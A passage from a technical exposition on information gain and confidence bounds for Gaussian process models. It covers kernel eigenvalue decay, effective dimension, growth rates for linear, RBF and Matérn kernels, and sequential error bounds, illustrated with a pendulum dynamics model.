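The bound holds for every D, so we can choose the D that makes it smallest. In the RBF model of the angle, ψ² = 2. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, keeping seven directions leaves a tail term of 223 nats. Keeping eleven reduces the tail to 1.8 nats and gives a total of 51.9 nats, the lowest for any D. Beyond eleven, each extra direction adds more to the rest of the bound than it removes from the tail.

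The best D, and with it the growth rate, depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay:

- Polynomial decay: suppose κ_m ≤ C m^(−p) with p > 1. The tail is then of order D^(1−p), and the two terms balance when D is about (n/log n)^(1/p). This gives γ_n = O(n^(1/p) (log n)^(1−1/p)).
- Exponential decay: suppose κ_m ≤ C exp(−c m^q) with q > 0. A multiple of (log n)^(1/q) directions is enough to make the tail negligible, and γ_n = O((log n)^(1+1/q)).

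(In the polynomial case, the printed proof leaves out a factor of 1/(p − 1) in the tail. This affects the constant and not the rate.)

### Are the eigenfunctions bounded?

The assumption is easy to check on the circle, where no wave exceeds √2. Nobody has verified it for the RBF or Matérn kernels on a cube in several dimensions. Vakili and colleagues support it by citing a paper on approximate GPs, but Janz and colleagues point out that the eigenfunctions in that paper belong to a different operator, the Laplacian on an enlarged domain. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) states that some results support the assumption in one dimension, but none does so rigorously for general compact domains when d ≥ 2 and ν > 1/2.

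Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that a kernel's eigenfunctions stay bounded. Janz and colleagues cite Zhou's (2002) counterexample of a smooth kernel whose eigenfunctions grow without limit, and a family of continuous kernels on spheres found by Minh, Niyogi and Yao (2006).

The RBF kernel violates the assumption if the domain is the whole real line and P is a normal distribution. The eigenvalues then decay geometrically, so bounded eigenfunctions would imply that γ_n grows like (log n)². But on the real line we can choose any number of inputs that are many lengthscales apart, and the gain from such inputs grows in proportion to n. So the eigenfunctions can't be uniformly bounded. The average gain over inputs drawn from P still grows slowly, because a normal distribution rarely produces distant inputs.

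None of this disproves the truncation rates on a cube. It leaves a hole in their proof, and two later approaches avoid the assumption.

### Moving the inputs onto a sphere

Iwazaki transfers the problem to a domain where the eigenfunctions are known explicitly. Each input x in the d-dimensional unit ball gets an extra coordinate, √(1 − |x|²), which places it on the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions.

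Adding the extra coordinate can't reduce the information gain for the RBF kernel. It multiplies each entry of the kernel matrix by the corresponding entry of another RBF kernel matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. Oppenheim's inequality, a standard result about entrywise products, then implies that det(I + K_n/λ) does not decrease. Any upper bound on the information gain for the sphere therefore also holds for the ball.

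On the sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which generalise the sines and cosines of the circle. The harmonics of each degree m form a group with the same eigenvalue. The peak of an individual harmonic can grow with its degree, but by the addition theorem, the sum of squares over a group is the same at every point, just as cos² mθ + sin² mθ = 1 on the circle. If one keeps or discards whole groups, the prior variance of the discarded part is therefore constant over the sphere, and the truncation argument works without a bound on individual eigenfunctions.

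In the angle example, this makes Seeger, Kakade and Foster's bound hold for every choice of inputs, not just on average. A thousand evenly spaced angles reach the bound almost exactly, so γ_1000 is 38.2 nats. Lifting maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto half of the circle, so 38.2 nats is also an upper bound on γ_1000 for an RBF kernel with lengthscale 1 on that interval.

The Matérn kernel needs more work, because the matrix of ratios between new and old entries may not be a valid kernel matrix. Iwazaki writes the Matérn kernel as a mixture of RBF kernels with different lengthscales. The very short and very long lengthscales contribute only a constant to the information gain. The proof divides the remaining lengthscales into bands, whose number is proportional to log n, and lifts each band separately. Summing over the bands gives a bound with one more factor of log n than that of Vakili and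 colleagues, and the result requires ν > 1/2.

This version also gives the bound's dependence on the size of the domain. For a ball of radius η, the leading term of the Matérn bound grows like (η/ℓ)^(2νd/(2ν+d)). With d = 4 and ν = 5/2, doubling the radius multiplies this term by about 4.7. The bound on information gain is therefore much lower when the inputs stay in a small region, and Iwazaki uses this to improve the guarantee for a bandit algorithm whose inputs gather around the maximum.

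*Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026) gives a more precise eigenvalue estimate for the RBF kernel. On the sphere, the eigenvalue for degree m falls roughly like m^(−m), faster than any exponential with a fixed base. This decay lowers the upper bound on information gain by a factor of (log log n)^d on any compact domain.

### A low-rank part and a small residual

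The sphere argument requires a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two points on the sphere. Janz and colleagues found a more general argument that doesn't use eigenfunctions. They first bound the effective dimension, then derive the information gain from it.

The effective dimension of a set of inputs is

d_eff = tr(K_n (K_n + λI)⁻¹) = Σ e_i/(e_i + λ).

An eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to the effective dimension, one equal to λ adds ½, and one far below λ adds about e_i/λ. In the RBF model of the angle, a thousand evenly spaced inputs have an effective dimension of 11.8, close to the number of directions above the threshold, which is eleven. The sum of the posterior variances σ_n²(x_i) over the inputs, all computed after the last observation, equals λ d_eff. Some papers call that sum the effective dimension.

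Suppose that for every whole number M there are two positive semidefinite matrices A and B such that A + B − K_n is also positive semidefinite. The rank of A is at most a constant times M^d, and every diagonal entry of B is at most ε_M². The bound then takes three steps:

1. The matrix K(K + λI)⁻¹ equals I − λ(K + λI)⁻¹, so it can only grow when K grows. Replacing K_n by A + B therefore gives an upper bound on d_eff.
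2. Split the n-dimensional space into the range of A and its orthogonal complement. No direction can count for more than 1, so the range of A contributes at most the rank of A.
3. On the complement, A is zero. A direction counts for at most its variance divided by λ, so this part contributes at most tr(B)/λ, which is at most n ε_M²/λ.

Adding the contributions gives

d_eff ≲ M^d + (n/λ) ε_M²,

where ≲ means "at most a constant times", with a constant that doesn't depend on n or λ. The inputs play no role beyond their number, so the bound holds for every path a controller might take.

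For a kernel of limited smoothness, A and B are built from a grid of (M + 1)^d points in the unit cube. A is the part of the covariance explained by the function's exact values at the grid points, and B is the rest. Then ε_M² bounds the variance that remains anywhere in the cube after a noise-free observation of every grid point. Equivalently, ε_M bounds the absolute value of any function with RKHS norm 1 that is zero at all the grid points. A smooth function can't rise far between closely spaced zeros, so ε_M shrinks quickly as the grid gets finer.

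For the Matérn kernel, ε_M is at most a constant times M^(−ν), for every ν > 0. Making the grid twice as fine divides this bound by 2^ν but takes about 2^d times as many points, so the growth rate depends on ν relative to d. The pendulum's four inputs lie on a three-dimensional surface because cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, so a grid over angle, velocity and torque needs only about M³ points. Bounds with d = 4 still hold but are slightly looser than necessary.

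A similar result covers kernels designed for a particular system. If the kernel has s continuous derivatives, then ε_M ≲ M^(−s/2). The exponent is s/2 because functions in the RKHS have only half as many derivatives as the kernel.

For the RBF kernel, Janz and colleagues replace the grid with an expansion in Chebyshev polynomials. The kernel extends to complex inputs without singularities, so the expansion's coefficients fall faster than exponentially.

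### Choosing M

A larger M raises the rank and lowers the residual. The best M makes the two terms roughly equal and depends on n and λ only through the ratio a = n/λ, which Janz and colleagues call the effective sample size.

When ε_M = M^(−s), the terms M^d and a M^(−2s) are equal at M = a^(1/(d+2s)), so d_eff grows at most like a^(d/(d+2s)). When ε_M = exp(−c M^(1/r)) with r ≥ 1, setting M to a large enough constant multiple of (log a)^r makes a ε_M² less than 1, and the rank term then dominates the bound. When ε_M = exp(−c M log M), the residual falls about as fast as the reciprocal of a factorial, so an even smaller M is enough.

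| Residual ε_M | M, up to a constant | Effective dimension | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M^(−s) | a^(1/(d+2s)) | a^(d/(d+2s)) | a^(d/(d+2s)) |
| exp(−c M^(1/r)) | (log a)^r | (log a)^(dr) | (log a)^(dr+1) |
| exp(−c M log M) | log a / log log a | (log a / log log a)^d | (log a)^(d+1) / (log log a)^d |

The Matérn kernel belongs in the top row, with s = ν, and the RBF kernel in the bottom row. Kernels with spectral densities like exp(−τ|ξ|^(1/r)) fall in between. An example with r = 1 is the one-dimensional kernel 1/(1 + h²), which has derivatives of every order but a singularity at the complex number h = i.

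### From effective dimension to information gain

The last column of the table follows from an exact identity. For any eigenvalue e,

log(1 + e/λ) = ∫ e/(e + t) · dt/t, with t running from λ to infinity.

Summing over the eigenvalues of K_n gives

½ log det(I + K_n/λ) = ½ ∫ d_eff(t) · dt/t,

where d_eff(t) is the effective dimension that the same inputs would have if the noise variance were t. The information gain is therefore half the area under the effective dimension, plotted against the logarithm of the noise variance, from the actual noise level upwards. The area is finite because d_eff(t) is never more than n/t.

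If the effective dimension grows like a power of n/t, it falls quickly as t increases, so most of the integral comes from t near λ. The information gain then grows at the same rate as the effective dimension, with no extra logarithmic factor. If the effective dimension grows like (log(n/t))^q, it falls slowly, so a wide range of noise levels contributes and the integral is of order (log a)^(q+1).

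The additional logarithm comes from directions that the data have already determined well. In the example of the angle, the constant function counts as 1 in the effective dimension but contributes 5.4 nats of information, and every tenfold increase in n adds another ½ log 10, or about 1.15 nats. With polynomial decay, the large majority of the directions that count toward the effective dimension are close to the noise level, where each contributes information of order one.

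Earlier work went in the opposite direction and derived the effective dimension from the information gain. It used an inequality that Janz and colleagues credit to Calandriello, Lazaric and Valko (2017):

½ d_eff ≤ ½ log det(I + K_n/λ) ≤ ½ d_eff (1 + log(1 + e_max/λ)),

where e_max is the largest eigenvalue of K_n. For a thousand evenly spaced angles, the limits are 5.9 and 69 nats, and the actual gain is 38.2. The upper limit treats every direction as if the data had determined it as well as the best one. For a Matérn kernel this adds an unnecessary factor of log n, which the integral identity avoids.

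## Growth rates for linear, RBF and Matérn kernels

On a bounded domain, with d, λ and the kernel's parameters fixed, the maximum information gain γ_n grows at the rates below. The last column shows how fast the bound on the average standard deviation along a path, √(C γ_n/n), falls.

| Kernel | Growth of γ_n | Polylogarithmic? | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log n | yes | √(d log n / n) |
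| RBF | (log n)^(d+1) / (log log n)^d | yes | n^(−1/2) times a power of log n |
| Matérn | n^(d/(2ν+d)) | no | n^(−ν/(2ν+d)) |

Information gain grows polylogarithmically with n for the linear and RBF kernels. For a Matérn kernel it grows as a power of n, however large the smoothness parameter ν. The exponent tends to zero as ν increases, which is consistent with the kernel's convergence to the RBF kernel. In August 2026, Janz and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds for the RBF and Matérn kernels, so those two rates are exact up to constant factors, which can be large.

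### The linear kernel

For inputs of length at most 1, the elliptical potential lemma already gave the bound

γ_n ≤ (d/2) log(1 + n/(dλ)).

If the domain is the whole unit ball and d divides n, this bound is exact, because sampling each of d perpendicular unit vectors n/d times gives K_n d nonzero eigenvalues, each n/d. The pendulum's inputs can't quite reach the bound, because cos θ and sin θ are never both zero, so no input lies entirely along the velocity or torque axis. For d = 4, ten times as much data adds at most 4.6 nats.

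### How the exponents came down

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first rates for all three kernels. To bound the gain of the greedy rule, they let each observation measure any weighted combination of function values whose weight vector has unit length, instead of the value at one input. The most informative combinations are then eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and the bound comes from dividing n observations among them in the way that gives the largest gain. For a continuous domain, they used finite sets of points that become denser as n grows and showed that the eigenvalues on these sets stay close to the Mercer eigenvalues.

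This gave d log n for the linear kernel and (log n)^(d+1) for the RBF kernel. For the Matérn kernel with ν > 1, it gave a power of n with an exponent that was much too high. The 2020 paper *Bandit optimisation of functions in the Matérn kernel RKHS* lowered the exponent by covering the domain with small cubes and fitting an independent GP in each. Vakili and colleagues then reached the current exponent by keeping only D eigenfunctions. The last column of the next table shows how much more data it takes to halve the bound on the average standard deviation when d = 4 and ν = 5/2, ignoring logarithms.

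| Source | Exponent of n | Value at d = 4, ν = 5/2 | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1)) | 0.80 | 1,024 times |
| *Bandit optimisation of functions in the Matérn kernel RKHS* | d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+2)) | 0.69 | 87 times |
| Vakili and colleagues | d/(2ν+d) | 0.44 | 12 times |

The gap is wider when ν is large compared with d but small compared with d². For example, with d = 20 and ν = 100, the first exponent is 0.68 and the current one is 0.09.

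The remaining improvements to the Matérn rate changed its logarithmic factors and the assumptions behind it. The bound of Vakili and colleagues has an extra factor of (log n)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) and assumes bounded eigenfunctions. Iwazaki removed that assumption in 2025, but the resulting bound has a larger factor, (log n)^((4ν+d)/(2ν+d)). At n = 10⁶, with d = 4 and ν = 5/2, these factors are about 4 and 59. The bound of Janz and colleagues does not assume bounded eigenfunctions and has no logarithmic factor.

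The RBF rate changed less. In 2026 Iwazaki divided it by (log log n)^d, which is about 48 for d = 4 and n = 10⁶.

### Lower bounds

Earlier lower bounds on γ_n were inferred from bounds on regret. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017) proved that every bandit algorithm must incur a certain amount of regret on some function. Other researchers had algorithms whose regret is at most about √(n γ_n), so γ_n must be large enough to keep this upper bound from falling below the lower one. According to Janz and colleagues, this argument gives the right power of n for the Matérn kernel, up to logarithmic factors. For the RBF kernel it gives only (log n)^(d/2−1)/(log log n)². With d = 4, that is less than log n to the first power, while the upper bound has the fifth power. Vakili and colleagues described the RBF bounds of the time as tight up to logarithmic factors, but this is a weak claim because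 the bounds consist entirely of logarithms.

Iwazaki (2026) found that a lower bound on regret for inputs on a sphere also has a factor of log log n, and conjectured that the factor was unavoidable. Janz and colleagues have since shown that the information gain does include this factor.

Their proof constructs inputs that are informative in many directions at once. For the Matérn kernel it has four steps:

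1. Suppose there are m perpendicular directions, and that the kernel matrix has variance at least θλ along every direction in their span. Then the information gain is at least (m/2) log(1 + θ).
2. Raising a kernel's spectral density at any frequency can only increase the kernel matrix. One may therefore replace the Matérn kernel with a more convenient kernel whose spectral density falls at the same rate, |ξ|^(−(2ν+d)), and which is exactly zero beyond a certain distance.
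3. Place the n inputs on an evenly spaced lattice in the unit cube. Because the new kernel vanishes at long distances, repeating it periodically through space doesn't change any entry of the kernel matrix. A periodic kernel splits into waves, and the wave with frequency vector m has variance of at least about n |m|^(−(2ν+d)) on the lattice.
4. This exceeds λ for all frequencies up to a constant times (n/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)). The number of such waves is the d-th power of that limit, or (n/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)), and each contributes at least a fixed amount of information.

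An evenly spaced grid reaches the Matérn rate, so a better proof could not lower it. With d = 4 and ν = 5/2, doubling the highest frequency that stands out from the noise takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much data. The data can then partly determine 16 times as many waves.

For the RBF kernel, the variance falls so fast with frequency that even squaring the amount of data doesn't quite double the limit. The lower bound uses inputs drawn at random from the cube. Janz and colleagues show that, for some draw, the leading Mercer directions each have at least nearly their average variance. That variance exceeds the noise variance by a factor that grows as a power of n, so each direction contributes on the order of log n nats.

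Such inputs are a worst case, and an algorithm may collect far less information. Iwazaki illustrates the difference with a one-dimensional function drawn from a Matérn GP with ν = 5/2 and noise variance λ = 3. One algorithm always observed where the variance was largest. The other, GP-UCB, searches for the maximum by choosing the input with the highest upper confidence bound. Over 200 observations, GP-UCB's inputs clustered around the maximum. From about the thirtieth observation, its information gain grew much like that from observing a single input n times, ½ log(1 + n/λ), which is only 2.1 nats for n = 200.

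### Other kernels

For a kernel that is the inner product of D fixed features, the linear bound holds with D in place of d. One example is the kernel ((1 + xᵀx′)/2)², which generates all polynomials of degree up to two. With four inputs, it has 15 features, including the product of sin θ and angular velocity that the linear pendulum model lacks. For n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, its bound is 66 nats, compared with 20.3 for the linear kernel.

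Kernels with a spectral density like exp(−τ|ξ|^p) fall between the RBF and Matérn kernels. If p > 1, γ_n grows at the same rate as for the RBF kernel, which has p = 2. If 0 < p ≤ 1, Janz and colleagues show that γ_n grows like (log n)^(d/p+1). This is polylogarithmic, but the exponent can be large. For p = ½ and d = 4 it is 9, and (log n)⁹ is about 18 billion at n = 10⁶.

The rational quadratic kernel, (1 + r²/(2αℓ²))^(−α), is a mixture of RBF kernels with different lengthscales. Some of these lengthscales are very short, so the kernel's spectral density falls only like exp(−c|ξ|), apart from a power of |ξ|. This is the case p = 1, for which the theorems of Janz and colleagues give a growth rate of (log n)^(d+1), faster than the RBF rate by a factor of (log log n)^d.

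### Sums and products

Modellers often build a kernel for dynamics by adding or multiplying simpler ones. For a sum, the determinant satisfies

det(I + (K₁ + K₂)/λ) ≤ det(I + K₁/λ) · det(I + K₂/λ),

so the information gain is at most the sum of the two separate gains. It is also at least as large as either of them, because adding K₂ can only increase the eigenvalues. The sum therefore grows at the rate of the faster-growing kernel. Adding even a small Matérn component to an RBF kernel makes the growth a power of n, although a small weight keeps the constant small.

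The growth rate is lower when f is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few inputs. If f is a sum of four functions of one coordinate each, with Matérn kernels of smoothness 5/2, the exponent is 1/6, compared with 4/9 for a single Matérn kernel of the same smoothness on all four coordinates.

If two kernels both have k(x, x) = 1, Oppenheim's inequality implies that their product's information gain is at least that of either factor, and it can be far larger. For example, the RBF kernel in d dimensions is a product of d one-dimensional RBF kernels, and each factor multiplies the growth rate by another log n/log log n.

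Multiplying two kernels increases the information gain only moderately if one factor has a finite number of features ψ₁, …, ψ_D. The product is then a sum of D kernels of the form ψ_j(x) k(x, x′) ψ_j(x′), where k is the other factor. The finite-feature factor is at most 1 on the diagonal, so no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, and each term has at most the information gain of k. The product's gain is therefore at most D times that of k.

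A kernel that is linear in the action suits systems in which the action has a linear effect, even if the strength of that effect depends on the state. The pendulum's next angular velocity is linear in the torque as long as the velocity stays within its limits. With the torque a rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, a suitable kernel is ½(1 + aa′) k(s, s′), where k is a kernel on the three state coordinates. This kernel has two features in the torque, 1/√2 and a/√2, so its information gain is at most twice that of k. If k is a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the exponent in the growth rate is 3/8, compared with 4/9 for a Matérn kernel on the state and torque together.

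### Dimension, lengthscale and domain size

For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the exponent is 1/6 when d = 1, 4/9 when d = 4 and 4/5 when d = 20. The exponent stays constant as d increases only if ν increases in proportion to d. The relevant d is the dimension of the set that the inputs can fill, which is three for the pendulum.

For the RBF kernel, d appears only in the exponents of log n and log log n. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the kernel's smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality". This is true in the limit of large n, but a robot with many joints can't collect enough data to approach that limit. With d = 20, the expression (log n)²¹/(log log n)²⁰ exceeds n until n is about 5 × 10²⁴.

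The RBF and Matérn kernels depend only on distance divided by lengthscale, so halving the lengthscale has the same effect as doubling the width of the domain in every direction. Doubling the side of a cube produces 2^d cubes of the original size. The total information gain is at most the sum of the gains within these smaller cubes, because the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks. For d = 4, halving the lengthscale therefore increases γ_n by a factor of at most 16. The factor is smaller for the Matérn rate because the n inputs are divided among the cubes. With ν = 5/2, the rate becomes 16 · (n/16)^(4/9), which is 4.7 times n^(4/9). Iwazaki's Matérn bound depends on the radius in the same way. His RBF bound allows a factor of 256 when the lengthscale is short compared with the domain, so the bound from small cubes is tighter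 in that case.

If each coordinate has its own lengthscale, as in PILCO, doubling the range of one coordinate at most doubles γ_n. If the pendulum's angular velocity stays between −4 and 4, restricting the domain to that interval gives a smaller bound than using the full range from −8 to 8.

If the inputs concentrate around a single point quickly enough, the information gain can grow polylogarithmically in n instead of as a power of n. Iwazaki proves this for the information gain in the GP-UCB regret bound when the function is drawn from a GP with a Matérn kernel and 2ν + d ≤ ν². For d = 4, this condition requires ν to be at least 3.24, so ν = 7/2 satisfies it and ν = 5/2 does not.

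### The rates as numbers

The next table evaluates the three expressions for d = 4 and ν = 5/2 with every constant set to one.

| n | Linear | RBF | Matérn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 28 | 1,130 | 22 |
| 10⁶ | 55 | 10,600 | 460 |
| 10⁹ | 83 | 45,300 | 10,000 |
| 10¹² | 111 | 133,000 | 215,000 |

At a million transitions, the RBF expression is 23 times the Matérn one, and it stays larger until n is about 2 × 10¹¹. A robot recording 20 transitions per second would need more than 300 years to collect that many.

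These numbers describe the shapes of the growth curves and are not measured gains. The first RBF entry is impossible as a gain when λ = 1, since a thousand uncorrelated inputs give only 347 nats and no kernel can exceed that. The crossing point also depends on arbitrary choices. Noise enters the rates by replacing n with n/λ, so setting λ = 0.01 moves the crossing to about 2 × 10⁹ transitions.

For d = 4 and equal lengthscales, the RBF information gain is at most 1.37 times the Matérn gain with ν = 5/2, for the same inputs and noise, at every n. This is because the RBF spectral density is nowhere more than 1.37 times the Matérn density. By the comparison of spectral densities that Janz and colleagues use in their lower bounds, the same factor bounds the RBF kernel matrix relative to the Matérn matrix, and therefore the information gain. The factor of 23 comes entirely from the missing constants,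 so the table doesn't show that an RBF model has more information left to gain than a Matérn model at practical amounts of data.

Polylogarithmic growth can also begin only after many transitions. For example, on the four-dimensional unit cube, a lattice with six points per side has 1,296 inputs, which are spaced two lengthscales apart for an RBF kernel with lengthscale 0.1. With λ = 0.01, these inputs carry at least 2,190 nats, or 73% of what the same number of uncorrelated inputs would carry. The maximum information gain of this model therefore grows almost in proportion to n over the first thousand or so transitions, and the logarithmic rate doesn't show how much the model can still learn. The numerical bound from the greedy rule includes all the constants, although Srinivas and colleagues call the calculation laborious.

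## From posterior variance to a high-probability error bound

A small σ_n(x) does not guarantee an accurate prediction at x. Since σ_n depends only on the inputs, two systems that visit the same inputs have the same σ_n, even if one transition function is ten times as large as the other. An error bound needs further assumptions about f and the noise, which enter through the confidence multiplier β_n. With high probability, the error at x is then at most β_n σ_n(x).

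The multiplier must be at least B, the bound on the RKHS norm of f. Before any data are observed, the prediction is zero and σ_0(x) = √k(x, x), but a function of norm B can be as large as B√k(x, x) at x, so the error can reach Bσ_0(x).

### Systematic error and noise

In the frequentist setting, let w_i be the noise in the i-th output, and let R be its scale, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The prediction μ_n(x) is a weighted sum of the outputs, Σ α_i y_i, with weights α = (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k_n(x). Since y_i = f(x_i) + w_i,

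f(x) − μ_n(x) = [f(x) − Σ α_i f(x_i)] − Σ α_i w_i.

The term in brackets is a systematic error, which would remain even if every w_i were zero. Let b(x) be its largest possible size for a function of norm 1, so that for f it is at most B b(x). The other term is the noise that enters the prediction through the weights. Writing out b(x) with the definition of α gives

σ_n²(x) = b(x)² + λ Σ α_i².

So σ_n(x) limits both kinds of error. The systematic error is at most B σ_n(x). If the inputs do not depend on the noise, the weights are constants as far as the noise is concerned, and Σ α_i w_i has scale R√(Σ α_i²), which is at most (R/√λ) σ_n(x). A standard tail bound then gives, at any one input x and with probability at least 1 − δ,

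|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ (B + (R/√λ) √(2 log(2/δ))) σ_n(x).

*Open Problem* (Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi, 2021) compares this bound, which is for inputs fixed in advance, with the bounds for sequential data. With B = R = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 3.7 for every kernel and every n.

### Inputs that depend on earlier noise

Data from a running system do not meet this condition. Even if an engineer chooses all the torques beforehand, a gust at one step changes the starting state of the next. The weights α_i then depend on the noise, and Σ α_i w_i can be much larger than calculated for constant weights.

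Planning strengthens the dependence. Suppose two gusts make a swing to the left look less effective than it is. The planner stops swinging left, so no later data correct the mistake. If the gusts had made the swing look too effective, the planner would have tried it again, and the new data would have corrected the error. Pessimistic errors therefore last longer than optimistic ones, but σ_n is the same in both cases.

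Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove a bound that holds however the inputs depend on earlier outputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all x and all n at once,

|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x), with β_n = B + R√(2(γ_n + 1 + log(1/δ))).

They set the model's λ to 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of observations, so the formula applies only when λ is close to 1. For any fixed λ, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, give a version that in the present notation is

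β_n = B + (R/√λ) √(2(γ_n + log(1/δ))).

They credit it partly to *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), which extended an earlier result for linear models to any RKHS. If the noise is Gaussian and the model has the right variance, R = √λ and the factor R/√λ equals 1.

Leaving out the division by √λ can invalidate the bound. Take the linear pendulum model with λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000. The general formula gives β_n = 7.8, while the formula for λ near 1 gives 1.7. After 1,000 observations at a single input, the error there is close to normal with standard deviation σ_n, and it exceeds 1.7 σ_n about 9% of the time. (Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi print the formula for arbitrary λ without the division.)

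### Where the log-determinant comes from

The proof bounds the noise by comparing it with random functions. With R = λ = 1, it has four steps:

1. Fix any function g and define M_n(g) = exp(Σ g(x_i) w_i − ½ Σ g(x_i)²). The input x_i is settled before w_i occurs, so each new factor has a conditional mean of at most 1. The expected value of M_n(g) therefore never rises above 1, however the inputs depend on the past. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.
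2. Average M_n(g) over functions g drawn from a GP with kernel k, independently of the data. The average is still a supermartingale. The values of g at the inputs are Gaussian with covariance K_n, so we can calculate the average exactly. It is det(I + K_n)^(−1/2) · exp(½ wᵀK_n(K_n + I)⁻¹w), where w is the vector of all the noise terms.
3. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 exceeds 1/δ at some time with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, we get wᵀK_n(K_n + I)⁻¹w ≤ 2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + K_n) for all n at once.
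4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise in the prediction at x is at most σ_n(x) times the square root of the left-hand side. Adding the systematic error, B σ_n(x), gives the bound.

The determinant enters in step 2. For one fixed g, step 3 would give a bound without it. But when inputs depend on past noise, the noise can correlate with many different functions, so the proof has to cover all of them at once. The log-determinant is twice the information gain of the inputs the system visited, and γ_n replaces it only when we need a value before collecting the data.

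The averaging in step 2 is a problem when the system visits an input twice, because K_n is then singular. Chowdhury and Gopalan avoid this by also averaging over independent random numbers, one for each observation, which in effect adds a small multiple η = 2/T of the identity to K_n. This changes the logarithm of the determinant's square root by at most Tη/2 = 1, which explains the 1 in their formula.

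### One input, all inputs and several coordinates

The bound for inputs fixed in advance is pointwise, meaning that it holds at any one x with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, it could fail at 50 of 1,000 inputs on average. A planner searches for inputs with a high predicted reward, so it is especially likely to pick those where the model's error makes the prediction too high. Planning therefore requires a uniform bound, which holds at all inputs simultaneously.

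A union bound makes a pointwise statement uniform over M inputs by replacing δ with δ/M. For 10,000 inputs and the constants above, the multiplier rises from 3.7 to 6.1. On a continuous domain, one can apply the union bound to a fine grid and use the continuity of f between grid points. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi give the resulting multiplier as order B + (R/√λ)√(d log n + log(1/δ)). The supermartingale bound needs no grid, because the inequality in step 3 does not involve x. It also covers all times, so it still holds if the learner uses the data to decide when to stop.

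A dynamics model makes one prediction for each of p state coordinates. With independent GPs, a union bound replaces δ with δ/p, which adds log p under the square root. For the pendulum, where p = 3, this raises β_n from 6.5 to 6.7 with a linear kernel, n = 1,000 and B = R = λ = 1.

*Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2018) instead treats the coordinate index as another input to a single GP, which then has pn observations. This allows correlations between coordinates and needs no union bound, but the multiplier contains γ_pn for the combined kernel. If the coordinates are independent, γ_pn is at least p γ_n. For the same pendulum model, the multiplier would be 9.6, even if B = 1 bounds the joint norm of all three coordinates.

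### Information gain enters twice

The model's error at x_i, just before the i-th output arrives, is at most β_n σ_{i−1}(x_i). Summing these errors and using the bound on the sum of standard deviations gives

Σ |f(x_i) − μ_{i−1}(x_i)| ≤ β_n √(2nγ_n / log(1 + 1/λ)).

One factor of √γ_n comes from the sum of standard deviations and the other from β_n, so the total error is of order γ_n √n and the average error is of order γ_n/√n.

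Consider a linear kernel with d = 4, B = R = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, using Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula.

| n | Bound on γ_n | β_n | Average standard deviation, at most | Average error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 0.179 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.9 | 8.6 | 0.0085 | 0.073 |

The bound for 1,000 transitions is useless because it is above 1. Since |f| is at most 1, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of at most 1. The bound falls below 1 after about 1,500 transitions and below 0.1 after nearly half a million. It is somewhat better with less noise. For λ = 0.01 and R = 0.1, the average error after 1,000 transitions is at most 0.73.

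If the learner updates the model only between runs, the same β_n multiplies the larger standard deviations, which stay fixed during each run. The total error is then at most β_n √(C n H γ_N), with C = 2/log(1 + 1/λ) as before. For the linear pendulum model with λ = 0.01, the bound after a thousand runs of 200 steps guarantees an average one-step error of at most 0.86, which is hardly better than predicting zero.

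The second factor of √γ_n matters most for Matérn kernels. The bound on the average error falls only if γ_n grows more slowly than √n, which requires ν > d/2. With d = 4, the bound does not fall for ν = 3/2. For ν = 5/2 it falls like n^(−1/18), so halving it takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as much data. If β_n grew only logarithmically, about 12 times as much would be enough. Counting the pendulum's inputs as three-dimensional reduces the 262,144 to 256. For linear and RBF kernels the extra factor is polylogarithmic, and the bound still falls like 1/√n up to logarithms.

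### Whether the extra factor is necessary

Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi asked in 2021 whether the √γ_n in the multiplier is unavoidable with sequential data or results from a weakness in the proof. They expected that a term of order d log n could replace it, but this turned out to be false in general.

Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, first showed this for a continuous-time version of the problem with Brownian observation noise. Each input has two parts, a_t and b_t. The path of b_t is fixed in advance, and a_t is a number that may depend on the past. The true function is either zero everywhere or a_t + φ(b_t), where φ is unknown and linear in the features of b_t. At each moment, the construction sets a_t to minus the current estimate of φ(b_t), so the expected output is zero in both cases.

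The data therefore never favour either hypothesis, and someone who initially gives each a probability of one half still does so at the end. But a_t varies, and this variation counts as information about its coefficient in the variance formula. The posterior variance of the coefficient therefore shrinks, even though the uncertainty about whether it is 0 or 1 remains.

For λ = 1, Lattimore calculates the smallest expected ratio of squared error to posterior variance that any estimator can achieve:

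¼ (1 + 2I − d_eff).

Here I and d_eff are the information gain and effective dimension of the fixed path b_t. If all the inputs were fixed in advance, the ratio would stay bounded. When most of the information comes from directions that the data determine well, the expression is of the same order as I, and the supermartingale bound cannot be improved much.

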